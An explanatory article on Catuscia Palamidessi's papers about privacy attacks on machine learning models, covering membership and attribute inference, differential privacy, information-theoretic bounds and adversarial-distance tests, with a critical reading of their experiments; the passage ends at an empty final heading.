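# Catuscia Palamidessi on privacy attacks against machine learning models

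## Privacy attacks and how Palamidessi's papers measure them

A privacy attack against a machine learning model is an attempt to learn something about the model's training data that the data's owner did not mean to disclose. The attacker may use the finished model or the messages that computers exchange while training it. Such attacks are possible because training fits a model to particular records, and neural networks tend to memorise some of them. The literature grew quickly, and *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020) reviewed more than 40 papers from 2014 to 2020. Researchers agree much less on how to measure the danger, which is the subject of several papers co-written by the computer scientist Catuscia Palamidessi.

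Palamidessi has been a director of research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, since 2002, and leads its COMETE team, according to her profile at LIX, the computer science laboratory of École Polytechnique. She came to privacy from the theory of concurrent programs. Her papers on machine learning draw on two lines of her earlier work. One is metric privacy, which she proposed in 2013 with Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, Miguel Andrés and Nicolás Bordenabe. It requires noise to make similar secrets hard to tell apart, but allows very different ones to be easier to distinguish. Its best-known use is protecting location by having a phone report a slightly wrong position, and a tool based on metric privacy has more than 300,000 users. The other is quantitative information flow, which measures a leak by how much it improves an attacker's guess. She and five co-authors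 set out that theory in the 2020 book *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow*. The research project she led from 2019 to 2024 also aimed to let people protect their data themselves, without having to trust whoever collects it, according to *Privacy and Utility Allied*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS.

### What the attacker wants

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict the right dose of a drug, using the records of 5,000 patients with a rare disease, including a patient named Marta. Each record holds the patient's age, weight, test results and a genetic marker.

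In *membership inference* the attacker already has Marta's record, or a good copy of it, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Everybody in the training set has the disease, so learning that her record was included reveals her diagnosis. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a medical study of a rare disease as an example of membership being sensitive in itself. People can also put the attack to benign use by testing whether a company trained on their data without permission.

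In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows part of Marta's record, such as her age, weight and dose, and uses the model to work out her genetic marker. The leak is what the attacker gains because the model was trained on her record. If the marker is common among heavy patients who need a low dose, anyone could guess it from published medical statistics, and the guess would be just as good if Marta had never visited the hospital.

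In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker tries to recover the record itself. If the hospital's model reads scans, a successful attack produces an exact or near-exact copy of Marta's scan. An image that looks like a typical patient's scan is a lesser result. NIST distinguishes the two, noting that the older "model inversion" attacks recover a representative of a class and cannot directly recover a training example.

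Papers differ in how they name privacy attacks. Rigaki and Garcia, for instance, count attribute inference as a kind of reconstruction, so a claim about "reconstruction" in one paper may not apply to what another paper calls by that name.

The simplest membership attack takes only a few lines of code. Training lowers the model's loss (its error score) on the training records, so the attacker computes the loss on Marta's record and answers "member" if it falls below a threshold. Another version, which needs more computation, uses *shadow models*. The attacker trains imitations of the hospital's model on other data. Because the attacker knows which records went into each imitation, they can then train a classifier to recognise how a model behaves on records it was trained on. NIST reports that the two approaches reach similar precision when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms.

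### What the attacker sees

An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs to the hospital's model and read its outputs. The output usually includes a confidence for each possible answer, but sometimes it is only the answer. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. This attacker can also run the model, and so can do everything a black-box attacker can. Any limit on white-box attackers therefore also applies to black-box attackers.

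An attacker who watches the training sees even more, because each update is computed from a small batch of records. Rigaki and Garcia also classify this as white-box access, but the difference matters a lot in practice, since a single update may depend on a handful of records while a finished model combines thousands over many steps. Rigaki and Garcia also distinguish a passive attacker, who follows the rules of the training and only observes (usually called "honest but curious"), from an active one, who interferes with the training.

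Palamidessi's papers differ in the access they give the attacker. In *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has the finished model's parameters but does not influence its training. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025), a passive attacker reads the updates.

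### The Bayesian attacker

When a real attack fails in an experiment, a better one may still succeed. Both papers therefore analyse an idealised *Bayesian attacker*, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always makes the guess with the highest expected gain.

Suppose 30% of patients like Marta have the genetic marker. Without other information, the attacker's best guess is "absent", which is right 70% of the time. The attacker then gives the model Marta's record with "present" filled in and checks whether the model's confidence is high or low. Assume it is high with probability 0.8 if she has the marker and 0.1 if she does not. These conditional probabilities form what information theorists call a *channel*, a table giving the probability of each observation for each possible secret. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives the probability of each combination of secret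 and observation.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Marker absent | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |

The attacker picks the larger entry in each column: "present" after high confidence, "absent" after low. The chance of being right is now 0.24 + 0.63 = 0.87. Access to the model has raised it from 70% to 87%, a factor of about 1.24. In symbols, with $\pi_x$ for the starting probability of secret $x$ and $C_{x,y}$ for the channel, the two success rates are

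$$\max_x \pi_x \quad\text{before, and}\quad \sum_y \max_x \pi_x C_{x,y} \quad\text{after.}$$

No other strategy can do better than 87% here. Any other rule also picks one entry per column, and the Bayesian attacker already picks the largest. An attacker with less computing power, or with a poor idea of the probabilities, sometimes picks the smaller entry. So any upper bound on the Bayesian attacker's success rate also applies to every attacker with the same observation and background knowledge.

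The qualification about background knowledge matters because someone who knows that Marta's sister has the marker starts from different probabilities and can end up well above 87%. The ceiling may also be far above anything that happens in practice, since nobody knows the true distribution of real patient records.

A leak can also leave the attacker's success rate unchanged. Suppose the model's confidence were high with probability 0.6 for patients who have the marker and 0.3 for those who do not. After seeing high confidence, the attacker should raise the probability that Marta has the marker from 30% to 46%. But "absent" is still the better guess whether the confidence is high or low, so the success rate stays at 70%. A different starting probability, or a different reward for a correct guess, would expose the leak. This is one reason to want a measure that covers all starting probabilities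 and rewards at once. Biswas and colleagues propose Bayes' capacity, which is meant to do this.

### Differential privacy

The standard defence is *differential privacy*, and it works by adding randomness to the training. Imagine that the hospital trains its model twice, once with Marta's record and once without it. If both runs are about equally likely to produce any given model, then nobody who looks at the model can learn much about whether she was there. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

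$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which NIST describes as the probability of accidentally leaking information.

The inequality limits how accurate a Bayesian attacker can be. When $\delta = 0$, training is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely to produce any given model with Marta's record as without it, and vice versa. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether she was in the training set can therefore reach odds of at most $e^{\epsilon}$ to 1, and is right with probability at most $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$. This limit is 52.5% for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 73% for $\epsilon = 1$, and over 99% for $\epsilon = 5$, where the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

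Real deployments often use large values of $\epsilon$. The 2020 US census release used $\epsilon = 19.61$, for which the permitted ratio $e^{\epsilon}$ is above 300 million. In that range, $\epsilon$ alone gives little information about the true leak. The analysis behind it is usually a worst case, so the leak may be much smaller, and the large value doesn't show that the census data are exposed. NIST recommends running actual attacks alongside the theoretical analysis to find out.

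Metric privacy changes the inequality in one place. It replaces the fixed $\epsilon$ with a distance between the two secrets:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

In a lecture at the Collège de France, Palamidessi presented this version, under the name d-privacy, as a common framework for two settings that people usually treat separately: a trusted body that collects everyone's data and adds noise, and participants who each add noise themselves. In practice the distance is multiplied by a scaling factor that is also called $\epsilon$, which has caused some confusion. Biswas and colleagues note that metric privacy can protect well with an $\epsilon$ in the hundreds, a value that would be almost meaningless under the original definition. So one can't compare two systems by their $\epsilon$ values unless both use the same definition.

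### Federated learning and DP-SGD

*Federated learning* lets, for example, twenty hospitals train one model together when none may send its records to the others. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which computes an update from its own records and returns only that update. The server averages the updates and sends out the new model. In the most common scheme, federated averaging, the hospitals return updated parameters. In others, they return *gradients*, the lists of numbers used to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss.

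Marta's record never leaves her hospital, but the gradient the hospital sends to the server depends on it. The party to worry about is therefore the server, which coordinates the training. An attacker there can start with a made-up record, compute its gradient, and adjust the record until that gradient matches the one the hospital sent. Without added noise, such attacks can recover training images exactly.

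Membership inference also works in this setting, but its success varies greatly between groups. Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, studied a scheme that sorts participants into groups with similar data and trains a separate model for each group. In an experiment with 200 participants and images of handwritten digits, they attacked the models with the shadow-model method. Their score averages the attacker's accuracy on members and on non-members, so blind guessing scores 50%. When a minority made up 10% of the participants, the attack scored 81% on the minority's model and 51.5% on the majority's. The minority's figure fell to 63% when it made up 30% of the participants, and to 52% when the two groups were equal.

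This happens because a model with few training records fits each of them more closely. The scores for the 10% case, weighted by the number of participants, average about 54%, which looks nearly safe and would hide the people most at risk. The paper proposes that the server attack its own models and tell participants the results for each one, so that they can give up some accuracy for a safer group. This lets participants avoid the risky models but, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, does not itself lower the risk of an attack.

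For a guarantee, the usual choice is *DP-SGD*, which NIST calls the most widely used differentially private algorithm for training models. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training a neural network in many small steps, each on a random batch of $L$ records. One step of DP-SGD goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss separately for each record $i$ in the batch.
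2. Clip it: if $g_i$ is longer than a fixed bound $B$, shrink it to length $B$. That is, divide $g_i$ by $\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / B)$.
3. Average the clipped gradients over the batch.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma B/L$ to every coordinate of the average.
5. Update the parameters by moving them a small distance against the noisy average.

Without clipping, an unusual patient can produce a gradient so large that no fixed amount of noise is certain to hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the average gradient by at most $B/L$. With $B = 1$ and a batch of 128, that is less than 0.008 for any patient. The setting $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to the largest change one record can cause.

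The protection weakens as training goes on, because every step releases some information, and the overall $\epsilon$ has to account for all the steps. Random batches help because each record is unlikely to be used in any one step. In the experiments of Biswas and colleagues, with batches of 128 from 60,000 records, that chance is only about 0.2%. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

In the federated version, each hospital performs steps 1 to 4 and the server performs step 5, so a curious server receives only the noisy average. Gaussian noise changes both the length and the direction of that average. Biswas and colleagues compare it with von Mises-Fisher noise, which changes only the direction.

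### Which number to trust

A hospital has several ways to measure how exposed its patients are. Del Grosso and colleagues note that researchers widely use success at membership inference to measure a model's privacy, partly because whether anyone could single out an individual matters under data protection law. But that success depends on the attack. One can use the generalisation gap (how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data) to get a lower bound on the best attacker's success, or look for better signals of membership, such as how much an input must change before the model misclassifies it.

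The $\epsilon$ of differential privacy doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it can be misread. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, warn that a single pair of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can lead readers to think that highly accurate attacks exist when they may not. Biswas and colleagues object that $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ describe protection against membership inference and need not indicate how well a system resists reconstruction. NIST says that differential privacy protects against both. The last two positions are compatible, because a guarantee can limit both attacks and still be a poor way to rank two systems by how well they hide Marta's scan. That leaves open which number measures how exposed the training data are, and to which attack.

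## Bounds on what any attacker can infer from a trained model

In a 2023 *Neurocomputing* paper on bounding information leakage, Del Grosso and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on the success of the Bayesian attacker, who always makes the best possible guess. The lower bound comes from the generalisation gap, which anyone with the training data and some fresh data can measure. The upper bound comes from how much information the model holds about its training records, and is much harder to compute.

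### The membership game

Del Grosso and colleagues define membership inference as a game:

1. The hospital draws a training set at random from the population and trains its model.
2. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a random record from the training set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the population.
3. The attacker receives that record and the model's parameters, and guesses how the coin fell.

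Both kinds of record come from the same population, so the record alone gives no hint of which kind it is, and a blind guess is correct half the time. The attacker knows the population's distribution and the training algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

Theorem 1 gives the Bayesian attacker's success rate in this game, which no other strategy can beat. Writing $T$ for the coin, $\theta$ for the parameters and $S$ for the record, it is

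$$P^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_t \Pr(T=t \mid \theta, S)\Big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta .$$

The second equality holds for a fair coin. Here $\Delta$ is the *total variation distance* between what the attacker sees on heads and on tails, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two cases. Suppose the event with the largest difference is that the model is very confident about the record, and this happens for 90% of members and 70% of non-members. Then $\Delta$ is 0.2 and the best attacker wins 60% of the time.

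This success rate is an average over records. If the model reveals 2% of patients with certainty and nothing about the rest, the best attacker succeeds only 51% of the time.

### A floor from the generalisation gap

Theorem 2 turns the generalisation gap into a guaranteed success rate. Suppose the loss always lies between $-L$ and $L$. If members and non-members had the same distribution of losses, the gap would be zero. To create a gap, some of the probability has to move from lower losses to higher ones. Moving 1% of it changes the average loss by at most 1% of the full range, $2L$. A gap of $g$ therefore requires moving at least a fraction $g/(2L)$, so the two distributions of losses are at least that far apart in total variation. An attacker who looks only at the loss can exploit the difference, which gives

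$$P^* \ge \frac12 + \frac{g}{4L}.$$

With $L = 2$ and a gap of 0.4, at least 10% of the probability has moved, and some attack succeeds at least 55% of the time.

The floor can be higher when the loss is never negative, since its range is then only $L$. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, had already analysed a simple attack for this case, in which the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by $L$. Its success rate is exactly $1/2 + g/(2L)$, or 60% in the example. Del Grosso and colleagues train their neural networks with a squared error between 0 and 2, so the floors they plot for those networks could be twice as far above 50%.

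Theorem 2 also covers losses that can be negative and coins that are not fair. Theorems 3 and 4 extend it to losses with no upper limit, provided very large losses are rare enough. The method is to pick a cut-off, treat it as the maximum loss, and subtract a penalty for whatever lies beyond it. Lowering the cut-off increases the penalty, but raising it makes the gap count for less.

### A small gap with a complete leak

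Del Grosso and colleagues show by a counterexample that a model with a tiny gap is not necessarily private, so the converse of Theorem 2 does not hold.

Their model is in effect a lookup table. For a record it was trained on, it returns the stored answer, so its loss is zero. For any other record, it returns an answer that is off by about $D$, with a little random noise that is always smaller than $D$, so its loss is positive. The generalisation gap is then $D$, which can be as small as one likes. Even with $D = 0.001$, where the model is almost equally good on training data and new data, an attacker can always tell whether a record was in the training data by checking whether its loss is zero.

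Nobody would train such a model on purpose. Del Grosso and colleagues argue that the behaviour could still appear in practice, because neural networks can approximate any reasonable function, including this one. That argument is weak, since a network's ability to represent a function doesn't make ordinary training likely to produce it.

An experiment by Yeom and colleagues comes closer to a real model. They had a dishonest trainer use secret keys to compute extra records from the real ones and add them to the training set, so that an accomplice who knew the keys could later query the model and learn which records it was trained on. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the accomplice found at least 99% of the members, and at least 90% of the records identified as members were correct. The gap in accuracy between training and test data never exceeded 5 percentage points,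 and the tampering lowered the model's accuracy by 1.4 points. Real networks can therefore generalise well and still reveal almost all of their members, though here the trainer had arranged the leak. A small generalisation gap doesn't rule out a leak, even though a large one can be a warning sign.

### A ceiling from mutual information

An all-clear needs a ceiling, which Theorem 5 provides. *Mutual information* measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The relevant amount here is $I(T;\theta \mid S)$, the information that the model's parameters give about the coin once the attacker has the record. A fair coin holds one bit, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For an attacker with success rate $P \ge 1/2$, the theorem requires, in nats,

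$$I(T;\theta \mid S) \;\ge\; \ln 2 + P\ln P + (1-P)\ln(1-P).$$

The right-hand side is zero at $P = 1/2$ and rises to $\ln 2$ at $P = 1$. If a model reveals at most 0.1 nats, about a seventh of a bit, no attack can succeed more than about 72% of the time. Near $P = 1/2$, the right-hand side grows only with the square of the attacker's advantage, so a small amount of information can allow a sizable advantage.

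The second part of the theorem in turn bounds $I(T;\theta \mid S)$ by the total information the parameters hold about the training set. This total also limits the probability of a large generalisation gap. A hospital that could keep it low would both protect its patients and avoid overfitting. Del Grosso and colleagues suggest targeting $I(T;\theta \mid S)$ directly, which they expect to harm the model's accuracy less.

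The mutual information between the training set and the model's parameters often gives no useful upper bound on what an attacker can infer. If training involves no randomness and the data are continuous, the parameters are an exact function of the training set and the mutual information can be infinite. This happens even in ordinary linear regression, which Del Grosso and colleagues use to test the theory. They avoid the problem by computing the information that the parameters contain about the one record in question, which is finite.

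### Linear regression, where the ideal attacker can play

In the regression experiment, the model predicts a number from 20 features, and the training data are noisy measurements at $n$ known points. The attacker sees a measurement at one of those points and has to decide whether it was used in training or is a fresh one. Every distribution is Gaussian, so the Bayesian attacker's choice has an exact formula. Del Grosso and colleagues simulated 10,000 games for each value of $n$, up to about 140.

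The generalisation gap is $2d\sigma^2/n$, where $d = 20$ is the number of features, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of training points. As the training set grows, the gap shrinks, and both the ideal attacker's success rate and its floor fall towards 50%. But the floor is loose. With only 20 training points, the fitted model passes through all of them, so the attacker is always right, while the floor is about 54%. With 100 points, the formulas give a floor of 50.6%, a success rate of roughly 58% for the ideal attacker and a ceiling of about 67%. A hospital would therefore think itself nearly safe if it knew only the floor, and would overestimate its risk if it knew only the ceiling.

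To carry out the ideal attack on a deep network, an attacker would have to compare how probable the exact parameters are with and without Marta's record, averaged over all the other records the hospital might have used. Del Grosso and colleagues write that computing this "seems computationally infeasible". The theory's strongest guarantee is therefore unavailable for the models people worry about most, and only the lower bound can be used in practice.

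### Image classifiers

Del Grosso and colleagues then trained networks with around 400,000 parameters on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They trained 100 networks for each of several training set sizes and ran three attacks that need only one query each. The first classifies an example as a member of the training set when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and the second does so when the loss is low. The third uses modified entropy, which combines confidence with whether the prediction is correct.

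As the training sets grew, the confidence attack's success fell towards 50% along with the floor. This supports using the gap as a warning sign, but it doesn't really test Theorem 2, which is true however these attacks perform. Del Grosso and colleagues note that an attack can score below the floor, since the theorem guarantees only that some attack reaches it.

They also compare their attacks with earlier ones on networks trained on 8,000 records. They measure *precision*, the share of records labelled "member" that are members, and *recall*, the share of members that the attack finds. Recall was above 0.99 throughout. The last column below gives the precision of an attacker who labels every record "member". For the first three rows, this figure assumes that 8,000 members were mixed with 10,000 test records.

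| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Labelling every record "member" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| Loss | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.444 |
| Modified entropy | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.444 |
| Yeom and colleagues | 0.505 | 0.694 | 0.500 |

The assumption is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The appendix gives a test set of 10,000 records but doesn't specify how many were used in this comparison. The fair-coin game can't have produced the figures, because with equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack with recall of 0.99 has a precision of at least 0.497, even if it labels every non-member a member. A mix of 8,000 members and 10,000 non-members fits almost exactly. If that mix is right, the three attacks labelled nearly every record a member, and even the best of them, the loss attack on CIFAR-10, mislabelled about 97% of non-members.

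The comparison with Yeom and colleagues is then misleading, because they used equal numbers of members and non-members. On MNIST, their attack also barely beats labelling everyone a member. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is real, although the networks also differed. None of this affects the theorems or the results for smaller training sets, but the table is no evidence that the three attacks work on networks trained on 8,000 records.

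### Guessing who wrote a digit

The last experiment tests attribute inference on *Pen-Based Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (1998), a UCI Machine Learning Repository dataset of 10,992 digits that 44 people wrote on a tablet. Del Grosso and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the digit from the movement of the pen, the number of strokes, the time taken and, unusually, the identity of the writer. The attacker knows everything except the writer, tries all 44 identities and keeps the one that scores best. Depending on the version of the attack, the best score is the highest confidence, the highest confidence in the correct digit, the lowest loss, or the smallest gradient of the loss, which requires white-box access.

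A random guess is right 2.3% of the time. With 100 training records, the attacker's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher. With large training sets, the attacker was still right about twice as often as a random guess, while the accuracy of the confidence-based membership attack had fallen close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A serious weakness of these figures is that handwriting itself can identify the writer. The formal framework assumes that what the attacker already knows is independent of the secret. That holds by design in the membership game, but hardly for pen strokes and the person who made them. If style identifies writers, the right baseline is not 2.3% but the success rate of someone who sees the strokes and knows how the 44 people write, but has no access to the network. The theory still holds, because the proof of Theorem 5 also covers the dependent case with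 exactly that baseline, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

The experiment also lacks a control group, because Del Grosso and colleagues attacked only digits from the training set. A network that has learned how writer 17 draws a seven may help an attacker recognise other sevens by the same person, including ones outside the training set. Yeom and colleagues had avoided this problem by subtracting the attacker's success on people outside the training set. Using data on 4,819 patients, they tried to infer genetic markers from a model that predicts warfarin doses. The attacker had an advantage on training patients that grew with overfitting, but a similar attack on film ratings failed.

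The missing baseline can matter a lot. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks with *imputation*, which fills in the missing value from general knowledge of the population without using the model. In one test, they picked the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a large dataset. An attacker with 5,000 other records from the same population was right for 62% of them using imputation, 60% with black-box access to the model and 64% with white-box access. With only 50 other records, the figures were 24%, 33% and 50%. A model can therefore reveal a lot to a poorly informed attacker, but much of what it reveals is about the population.

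For the digits, this objection is strongest when the training sets are large. With 100 records, the network is trained on about two digits per writer, which is very little to learn a style from, so the 25-point gain could plausibly come from memorised records. With 8,000, it is trained on about 180 per writer, and the remaining advantage could well come from style.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Formalizing Attribute and Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021) argued that a model which resists membership inference is also safe from more severe attacks. The digit results may still be consistent with this, even though attribute inference did twice as well as chance when membership inference had almost stopped working, because the two scores are on very different scales. Suppose the whole advantage came from training records, so that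 the attacker names the writer correctly for 4.6% of members and 2.3% of non-members. Yeom and colleagues showed that one can turn such an attack into a membership test by answering "member" whenever the guessed writer is the true one. That test would be right 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

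## Detecting training images by how hard they are to misclassify

Confidence and loss turned out to be weak signs of training-set membership for networks trained on many records. Del Grosso, Jalalzai, Palamidessi and two colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how much an image must change before the network misclassifies it. They presented the method at the computer vision conference CVPR, in *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*. In their experiments, this attack performed best among those that need no training samples, but later comparisons have been much less favourable.

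### Adversarial distance

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. In a well-known case, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. People who build such examples usually want a change too small to notice, but for a membership test only the size of the change matters, whether or not it is visible.

Training lowers the network's loss on the training images, and an adversarial-example algorithm alters an image to raise that same loss. Del Grosso and colleagues therefore expected the algorithm to need a larger change for training images. Their test has three steps:

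1. Run the algorithm on the image until the network confidently gives a wrong answer, and call the change $v$.
2. Measure the size of the change, $\lVert v\rVert_p$. This is the *adversarial distance*.
3. Answer "member" if the distance is at least some threshold $\tau$.

An image that the network already misclassifies needs no change, so its distance is zero.

Several norms can measure the size of the change to an image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The main results use $\ell_\infty$, which runs from 0 to 1 because the pixel values do.

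The algorithm, Auto-PGD, repeatedly moves the image a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta_k \nabla_x \ell(x_k)\big),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $P$ brings the image back into the allowed range. Computing the gradient requires white-box access. Del Grosso and colleagues expect the algorithm to find roughly the smallest change that works. But the formula only seeks a higher loss, not a smaller change, so the distance also depends on the path the algorithm happens to take.

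The attacker can compute the distance from just the image, its label and the network. Several rival attacks train a classifier to recognise members, so the attacker must already know some of the training images. But choosing a good threshold is harder without such knowledge. Del Grosso and colleagues chose the thresholds for the paper's reported accuracies using images whose membership they knew.

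### Results on four public networks

Del Grosso and colleagues attacked four networks that other people had trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They compared 10,000 of the 50,000 training images with the 10,000 test images, and repeated this 20 times with a different selection of training images each time. The results varied by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the networks and test images stayed the same, so this doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone retrained the networks.

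A test's *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels "member". Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the test miss more members. *AUROC* summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect test gives 100%.

| AUROC (%) | Loss | Adversarial distance | Intermediate outputs (needs known members) |
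|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.69 | 84.35 | 57.92 |
| ResNet | 58.66 | 84.53 | 96.59 |
| ResNext | 72.57 | 89.24 | 93.62 |
| DenseNet | 70.85 | 82.76 | 99.17 |

The last column shows results for an attack from Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, which trains a classifier on the outputs of the network's final layers. It beat adversarial distance on three of the four networks, though it did little better than guessing on AlexNet. Del Grosso and colleagues write that their test also surpasses such attacks on ResNext, but it does so only in accuracy (89.1% against 86.4%), not in AUROC.

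On an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, adversarial distance reached an AUROC of 77.78%. No other attack did better than about 60%.

The results depend heavily on the norm. On DenseNet, the AUROC falls from 82.8% to 68.0% with $\ell_2$ and to 59.4% with $\ell_1$. On AlexNet, ResNext and DenseNet, the $\ell_2$ version does about as well as the simple loss attack or worse. The norm also limits the algorithm's search, so it affects which changes the algorithm finds as well as how their size is measured. Still, if members were simply harder to misclassify, the advantage should not depend so much on how the change is measured. These figures appear in the paper's supplement without explanation.

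### How much of the signal is plain error

Networks make more mistakes on new images than on training images. One can therefore guess membership without computing any distance, by answering "non-member" whenever the network misclassifies the image. This is the simple attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

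$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

Rezaei and Liu give the training and test accuracies of three of the four CIFAR-100 networks and of the CIFAR-10 AlexNet.

| Accuracy (%) | Error rule | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 85.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.8 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 58.6 | 82.6 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 57.3 | 80.0 |

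On the CIFAR-100 AlexNet, the model's misclassifications could account for most of the test's advantage over guessing, but on the other models most of it must come from something else. The published rates for ResNet imply that the test flags about 94% of members and 23% of non-members as training images. If every misclassified image falls below the threshold, the test flags about 98% of correctly classified members and only 31% of correctly classified non-members, which would be a strong signal of membership.

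Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, found little such signal in similar attacks, which also measure how far an image is from a wrong answer but see only the network's labels. Xu argues that giving misclassified images a distance of zero mixes the error rule into these attacks and makes them look better the more the network overfits. When Xu tested them only on correctly classified images, most could hardly separate members from non-members.

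### The dispute with Rezaei and Liu

Rezaei and Liu had reached the same conclusion in 2020 using the public networks that Del Grosso and colleagues later attacked. They measured each image's distance to the *decision boundary*, where the network's predicted class changes. Among images that ResNet classified correctly, the average distance was 52.6 for training images and 53.3 for test images, and an attack based on this distance was right 49% of the time. They concluded that networks respond similarly to training and test images, and that no attack they tried combined high accuracy with few false alarms.

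Del Grosso and colleagues reply that adversarial distance is a different quantity, because their algorithm continues past the boundary until the network is confidently wrong. They also repeated some of the 2020 experiments and got different results. The largest difference was in the accuracy of Rezaei and Liu's own attack on intermediate outputs. The original paper reported 54% on ResNet and 65% on DenseNet, while the repetition found 92% and 98%.

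The results disagree partly because the repetition used the last two layers together, while Rezaei and Liu's figures are for the last layer alone. Del Grosso and colleagues' last-layer version scored 63% on DenseNet, close to the original 65%, but it still scored 81% on ResNet, against the original 54%. Neither paper explains the ResNet gap, so it is hard to accept either side's general conclusion. The last layers of some networks can reveal a lot about membership, contrary to what Rezaei and Liu suggest, but that doesn't confirm the results for adversarial distance.

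### Whether the test is reliable

Del Grosso and colleagues conclude that membership attacks can "reliably distinguish training samples from non-training ones", citing accuracies above 82%. At the thresholds they chose, the false positive rates were 20.6% on AlexNet, 23.0% on ResNet, 20.4% on ResNext and 33.4% on DenseNet.

Suppose an investigator applies a test with the ResNet rates to 10,000 scans, 100 of which a hospital used for training. The test flags about 94 of those 100 and about 2,280 of the other 9,900. Only 4% of the flagged scans were used for training, so a flag is poor evidence about any one patient, and "reliably" overstates how well the test works.

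Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should instead report how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Average accuracy can hide an attack that exposes a few people with near certainty, and it can make a weak attack look threatening. For example, the loss attack was 60% accurate on a network that classifies 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but it was useless for identifying members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, as the attack predicted.

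Their alternative, the *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA), accounts for some images being easier to classify than others. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the image in question and some without it, and records each model's loss on that image. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group of losses and checks which curve better matches the real network's loss. At low false positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many training images as earlier attacks.

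The CVPR paper doesn't report how many members adversarial distance finds at such rates, and its $\ell_\infty$ version may be unable to reach them. When Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it for *LeakBoost*, the distance was often exactly 0 or 1. If many non-members share the top score, no threshold can flag a few members without also flagging all those non-members. The CVPR paper's own figures fit this explanation, since a score with only two values has an AUROC equal to its accuracy. On the four CIFAR-100 networks, AUROC and accuracy differ by less than one percentage point for the $\ell_\infty$ version and by about three to five for the $\ell_2$ version. The $\ell_\infty$ difference is larger on the CIFAR-10 AlexNet, at about two points.

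### How the method fares in later comparisons

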